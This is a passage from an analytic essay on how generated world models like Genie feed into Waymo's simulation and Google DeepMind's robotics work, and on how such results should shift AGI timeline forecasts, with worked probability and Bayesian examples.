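Genie 3 gives Waymo's model knowledge from videos that no Waymo car recorded, so the model can generate rare events such as an elephant on the road. Waymo's own data connects that knowledge to the sensors on its cars. The company said its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver and billions more in simulation, but gave no figure for how much the new model had improved their driving. Most of those simulated miles must predate the model, since Waymo had used other simulators for years.

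The relevant comparison is therefore between the new model and Waymo's older simulators. Waymo could train one copy of its driving software with the new model and another with the older simulators, then compare how the two copies handle near misses from its logs. Counting crashes would take far too long, because a car may meet the events that Genie adds only once in millions of miles.

### Draughts and Scrabble without a robot

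In Google DeepMind's draughts demonstration, captions from Gemini 4 Argon guide a simulated Apollo robot in Genie 4. The purpose is to rehearse a robot's task before trying it physically. The demonstration shows that a language model can direct a generated robot through a series of steps, a small example of the hybrid that Google DeepMind wants to build.

The output is a video, so someone would still have to convert it into motor commands, perhaps with an inverse dynamics model. Google DeepMind appears not to have published a success rate for the task on a physical robot, or a comparison with a robot that plays without rehearsing.

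Argon has done something similar with Gemini Omni, Google's video model. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes how Argon directed a pair of generated robot hands to arrange five Scrabble tiles into the word "ARGON". Over 33 steps, Argon wrote a caption with exact timings, looked at the resulting frames and revised its next caption. It was instructed to request one simple movement at a time and to state which parts of the table become empty after a tile moves. Otherwise, the video model might have left a copy of the tile behind. If so, the language model was supplying part of the simulation, because a good world model should show the gap left by a moved tile without a caption describing it.

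The same post by Rao also describes a task completed on a real robot. Argon had Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, drop drink cans into a pedal bin. Argon first built a simulated copy of the bin in MuJoCo, a hand-written physics engine, and used it to practise balancing on three legs. Spot then stepped on the real pedal and dropped the can in. Simulation helped with a new task here, but the evidence is one filmed success, and Rao gives no success rate with or without the practice. The post also shows Argon using a real robot arm to put a napkin into a mug without a simulator.

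### The Mercedes-Benz result

Google DeepMind's most impressive recent result with a physical robot came in November 2026, when it announced the robot model Gemini Robotics 2.5. Apollo 2 robots running the model worked on active production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany. They moved loose metal brackets from crates to trays in the order each car needed, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). They succeeded 96% of the time in what the company calls a pilot.

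It is unclear from the press coverage whether the 96% refers to brackets or trays. If it refers to brackets and a tray holds ten, only about two-thirds of trays would be free of errors, unless the robot fixed its mistakes. It reportedly corrected some gaps by itself. Kanishka Rao, a director at Google DeepMind, said the remaining 4% would be difficult to close, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*.

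The model was developed partly with simulation. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) explains that Argon built a "digital twin" of a scene recorded by real cameras and generated thousands of simulated attempts. Google DeepMind combined these with real demonstrations to help robots learn to handle new objects and scenes faster. Training also used 5,000 hours of data about touch during manipulation.

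It is much less clear whether a *learned* simulator contributed. Rao's October post describes Argon's digital twins as MuJoCo scenes that Argon writes, with ordinary code calculating the physics. If the twins for Gemini Robotics 2.5 work the same way, they are conventional simulators written by an AI, and their success is little evidence about Genie. The coverage doesn't link Genie to the factory work or specify whether the simulated attempts included brackets and trays, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* page doesn't mention simulation.

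Jeff Cardenas, chief executive of Apptronik, which makes Apollo, said that the models improved a lot in a few weeks of further training and lost very little performance when they moved to the factory. This doesn't necessarily mean the sim-to-real gap is small, because he may have been comparing the factory with a laboratory full of real robots. Measuring the gap would require the success rate in simulation, which the company hasn't given.

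The further training may explain much of the 96% success rate in the factory. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the previous model, Gemini Robotics 2, succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb, but only 36% at screwing one in and 32% at a task with a dustpan. Google DeepMind says that version 2.5 raises success rates by 30% to 100%, depending on the task. If this is relative to Gemini Robotics 2, a task at 36% would rise to between 47% and 72%, still far below 96%. Google DeepMind's head of robotics, Carolina Parada, acknowledged that developers have to choose between the greatest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many different tasks.

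Google DeepMind would need to train versions of the model with and without simulation to find out how much it helped. Even then, the answer might depend on whether simulation is counted before or after real demonstrations. Suppose demonstrations alone gave a success rate of 60%, simulation alone gave 10% and the two together gave 85%. Simulation would add 10 points if counted first and 25 if counted second, because each kind of data makes the other more useful. For a developer who already has the demonstrations, simulation would add 25 points, and the main question is whether spending the same money on recording more demonstrations would have added more.

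### Checking a world that has no original

When a robot's policy fails in a generated shop, the developer doesn't know whether the policy or the simulator is at fault. If a jar slides off a wet shelf, for example, the developer can't check whether it should have fallen, because the generated shop has no original to compare it with. A recording of a real shop would show whether the jar fell.

The usual reply is that regular tests on real machines supply the missing facts. Developers don't have to check every generated scene. They can run the policy from the same starting positions in the simulator and on a real robot, and use the differences to correct the rest of the simulated results:

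corrected rate = simulated rate + the average of (real result − simulated result)

Suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of 10,000 simulated attempts. In 50 paired trials, each run both in simulation and on the real robot, the outcomes match 42 times, the policy succeeds only in simulation six times, and it succeeds only on the robot twice. The success rate in these trials is therefore 4/50, or 8 percentage points, lower on the robot than in simulation. Subtracting this difference from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 62% for the real robot.

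These 50 paired trials are about as informative as 77 ordinary trials on the real robot. If the simulator had disagreed with reality only twice, both times by overestimating the robot's performance, the paired trials would have been as informative as about 290 ordinary ones. A better simulator therefore reduces the number of real tests needed but doesn't eliminate them. Developers also have to repeat the tests after each round of training, because the new policy may have encountered a simulator error that the old one didn't.

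This reply works well for jars and metal brackets, which developers can test cheaply, but it is weaker for accidents. A thousand real trials without an injury show only that the injury rate is probably below about three in a thousand, which could still be far too high for a robot that makes thousands of movements a night. Waymo also can't repeatedly test what its cars do when a real elephant steps in front of them. It can test its sensors on elephants at a safari park and its brakes on a wet track, but it has to rely on the simulator for the combination.

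## What world-model results should change in AGI forecasts

Demis Hassabis shortened his AGI timeline more than once in 2026. Google DeepMind opened Genie 3 to subscribers and announced Genie 4 the same year, but his explanations for the shorter timeline have little to do with Genie.

### How Hassabis's date moved

In December 2025, Hassabis said that AGI could still be five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide. In May 2026, he told Axios that he broadly expected it around 2030 and thought 2029 was possible. By October, he expected it within two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said in a Wall Street Journal Magazine profile, which also appeared in Mint as *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*.

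The trend is less clear over a longer period. Hassabis put AGI three to five years away in January 2025, according to Kantrowitz's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (2025), and the October 2026 estimate falls inside that window. A 2025 TIME profile gave five to ten years. In April 2026, he said there was a very good chance of AGI within five years and that the lab was on track with Shane Legg's 2010 forecast of 20 years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. Some of the variation may reflect how loosely people answer this question in interviews.

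In May, Hassabis credited agents and his growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path. He also said coding agents were making engineers much more productive, which he called "soft self-improvement". The October profile gives no reason for the latest change. Tom's Guide attributes part of it to agents but relies on the May interview.

He also seems to have become less sure that AGI needs new ideas. In Kantrowitz's *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, an interview at Davos in January 2026, he leaned towards thinking it would take one or two more big innovations. In April, he put the odds of that at about 50-50, according to StationLM's transcript, *How to Build the Future* (2026).

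None of these explanations mentions progress on world models. At Davos, Hassabis did call them "essential for AGI" because a system needs them to plan over long periods in the real world. But in the same interview, he put AGI five to ten years away, his longest estimate of the year. If AGI needs something that developers haven't finished building, we have a reason to expect it later. Better world models could then bring the date closer, but Hassabis hasn't said that they have.

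### Why the panel's date is 20 years later

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Hassabis was saying 2030 at about the same time.

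Under the panel's demanding definition of AGI, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The cost limit could matter, because GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect run on ARC-AGI-3 cost about 26 times as much per game as the human testers. The forecasts are also for when more than half the panel would *agree* that AGI exists, which might be years after a system first qualifies.

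Hassabis's definition is stricter in other ways. At Davos, he said that an AGI should be able to come up with a new theory of physics or a new genre of art, and that it should also have physical intelligence, such as an athlete's control of their body. The panel's AGI would need none of this, which alone should put his date later than the panel's.

Legg's forecasts give some idea of how much the definition of AGI can matter. He gives a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, and was still comfortable with that in September, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. The Decoder reports that he expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. If going from typical human abilities to the whole range of human cognition takes at most six years, different definitions probably don't explain most of a 20-year gap.

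The conditional question makes the gap look smaller than it is. The panel first estimated the chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, and the median expert said 80%. The date of 2050 assumes that it does. The experts also gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, on the same assumption. Multiplying by 0.8 removes the assumption:

- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
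- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The overall chance therefore reaches 50% only in about 2057. This figure is rough because it combines the medians of two separate answers and assumes that the chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065.

So most of the gap is a real disagreement about the pace of progress, and on two questions the panel has looked too cautious. One was about the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success. The research organisation METR tracks this, measuring a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

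The other question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the panel's founding report, reported that the median expert gave this a 60% chance. OpenAI announced its solution to one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

These are good reasons to bring the panel's date forward somewhat. They are weaker reasons to adopt Hassabis's date, because a program can check answers in software and mathematics but not in many of the occupations in the panel's definition. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, goes further than the panel's caution requires and rules out AGI this decade, based on the abilities Hassabis himself listed at Davos.

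### How far one result should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster starts from the panel's implied 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and then hears about a new result. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the result if AGI will arrive by 2039, divided by the chance of seeing it if AGI won't. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by a ratio of 1.2 raises the odds to 0.3, or a probability of about 23%. A ratio of 3 raises them to 0.75, or about 43%.

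The ratios in this table are illustrations, not measurements:

| Result | Likelihood ratio | New chance of AGI by 2039 |
|---|---|---|
| A new Genie with better pictures and longer scenes | 1.2 | 23% |
| A factory deployment like the one at Mercedes-Benz | 1.5 | 27% |
| A large gain on held-out tasks after training in generated worlds | 3 | 43% |

A new version of Genie is only weak evidence that AGI is near, because Google has commercial reasons to release one even if AGI is 50 years off. A forecast that already assumed world models would keep improving should hardly change when they do.

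Deploying a robot in a factory is harder than demonstrating it, since the robot has to work with real brackets. But a company can succeed by training the robot thoroughly for one job, which needn't make it more general. The result also matters more under some definitions of AGI than others. The panel's definition covers only non-physical work, so a ratio of 1.5 may be too high for its forecast. That ratio is more reasonable for a forecast using Hassabis's definition, which includes physical intelligence.

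*Held-out* tasks are ones the developers kept out of training. To meet the last row's condition, an agent trained in generated worlds would have to do much better at unfamiliar kinds of work than a copy given the same amount of ordinary practice. The ratio of 3 could come from a 45% chance of seeing this by 2030 if AGI is coming by 2039, and a 15% chance if it isn't. SIMA 2's training experiment in Genie 3 belongs much nearer the top of the table because it included no test outside Genie.

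A forecaster who would raise the forecast if the result appeared should also lower it if the result doesn't appear. Using the same figures, the chances of not seeing it by 2030 would be 55% and 85%, a ratio of about 0.65, so the forecast should fall from 20% to about 14%.

Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence twice. Ten impressive videos from one series of models mostly provide the same information, that the lab is getting better at generating video. Treating them as independent, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 each, would raise the forecast from 20% to 61%, even if none of them tested transfer.

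### Why the slowest part sets the date

In the April interview, Hassabis listed what AI still lacked: continual learning, long-term reasoning, some aspects of memory, and consistency. He thinks AGI will require all of them. If he is right, AGI arrives only when the last one does:

date of AGI = the latest of the dates at which each requirement is met

Suppose AGI needs four things, and developers will achieve them on these invented dates:

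| Requirement | If world models come first | If world models come last |
|---|---|---|
| World models | 2029 | 2035 |
| Memory | 2030 | 2030 |
| Reliability | 2031 | 2031 |
| Continual learning | 2032 | 2032 |
| **AGI** | **2032** | **2035** |

If a breakthrough brings good world models two years sooner, they arrive in 2027 in the first case, but AGI still arrives in 2032. In the second case, AGI moves from 2035 to 2033. A five-year speed-up in that case would bring AGI forward by only three years, because continual learning would then be the slowest part.

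Continual learning could easily be the slowest. A model's network normally stops changing after training, so developers put whatever it needs to remember into its context window, the text and other data it can take into account at once. Hassabis agreed with a description of this as "duct tape", and said that a million tokens hold only about 20 minutes of live video. At that rate, the supermarket robot would need 24 million tokens to record one eight-hour shift, and it would still have to find the relevant moment in that record. Improving the generated shops wouldn't solve this problem.

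AI systems can also be unreliable at tasks that can already be simulated perfectly. Hassabis sometimes plays chess against Gemini and reads its reasoning. He has seen it consider a move, identify it as a blunder, fail to find a better one and play it anyway. Programmers have been able to simulate chess exactly for decades, so a poor simulator didn't cause the mistake.

In practice, the dates are uncertain, so progress on any requirement helps a little. Suppose each of the four has a 70% chance of being ready by 2030, independently of the others. The chance that all four are ready is 0.7⁴, or 24%. If world models were certain to be ready, the chance of all four would rise only to 0.7³, or 34%.

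This arithmetic is also a problem for Hassabis's short estimate. If the four requirements are independent, each needs about an 84% chance of being ready for there to be a 50% chance that all of them are. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions how he can expect solutions so soon when he seems unsure that his list is complete. It suggests forecasting each missing ability separately, including world models. That would show which ability a forecaster expects to take longest, and therefore which results should change the date. Hassabis's best reply is that the requirements aren't independent. He thinks there are at most one or two big ideas left to find, and one idea might solve several problems.

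### Whether simulation could speed up everything

Practice in simulated worlds might be one of those ideas. An agent could spend the equivalent of years in thousands of generated workplaces, with rewards for remembering useful facts and adapting when conditions change. It could encounter rare failures often enough to learn to handle them, and see the long-term consequences of its decisions. Better world models would then help with memory, reliability and continual learning too. If they raised the chance of meeting each of the four requirements by 2030 from 70% to 85%, the chance of meeting all four would rise from 24% to 52%.

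AdA's quick adaptation to new XLand games gives some support to this. Hassabis thinks DeepMind's best past work on continual learning was on programs such as AlphaZero, but he warns that games are much easier than the real world and that the methods may not carry over.

He has also said that this kind of method works when there are a huge number of possible solutions, a clear objective to measure them against, and either enough data or a simulator that can generate plenty of realistic examples. Go meets all three conditions, but ordinary jobs often lack a clear objective. For example, nobody can write down a score for handling a customer's complaint well.

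The third condition is difficult too, because a learned simulator can generate unlimited experience and still leave out whatever was missing from the recordings it was trained on. Hassabis, for example, thinks a full simulation of a living cell is probably about ten years away, which is well after his date for AGI. He thinks this is partly because nobody can yet film a live cell in enough detail.

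The optimistic case also depends on simulated workplaces staying consistent for as long as the lessons take. An agent can't practise remembering last month's instructions in a world that lasts a few minutes. The agent must also be able to absorb new lessons without losing old ones. SIMA 2's game training made it worse at science questions, so more experience can make an agent less general if the training method is wrong.

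Faster AI research could relieve several bottlenecks at once without any of these assumptions about simulation. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over Google DeepMind in August, attributes the lab's recent gains to AI that helps develop its successors, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). Some forecasters already base their forecasts mostly on this kind of acceleration. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a model that originally used METR's measurements of coding ability to predict when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI. For someone who forecasts this way, a new version of Genie matters mainly if it speeds up research, and an agent that can run a month of experiments without help would matter much more.
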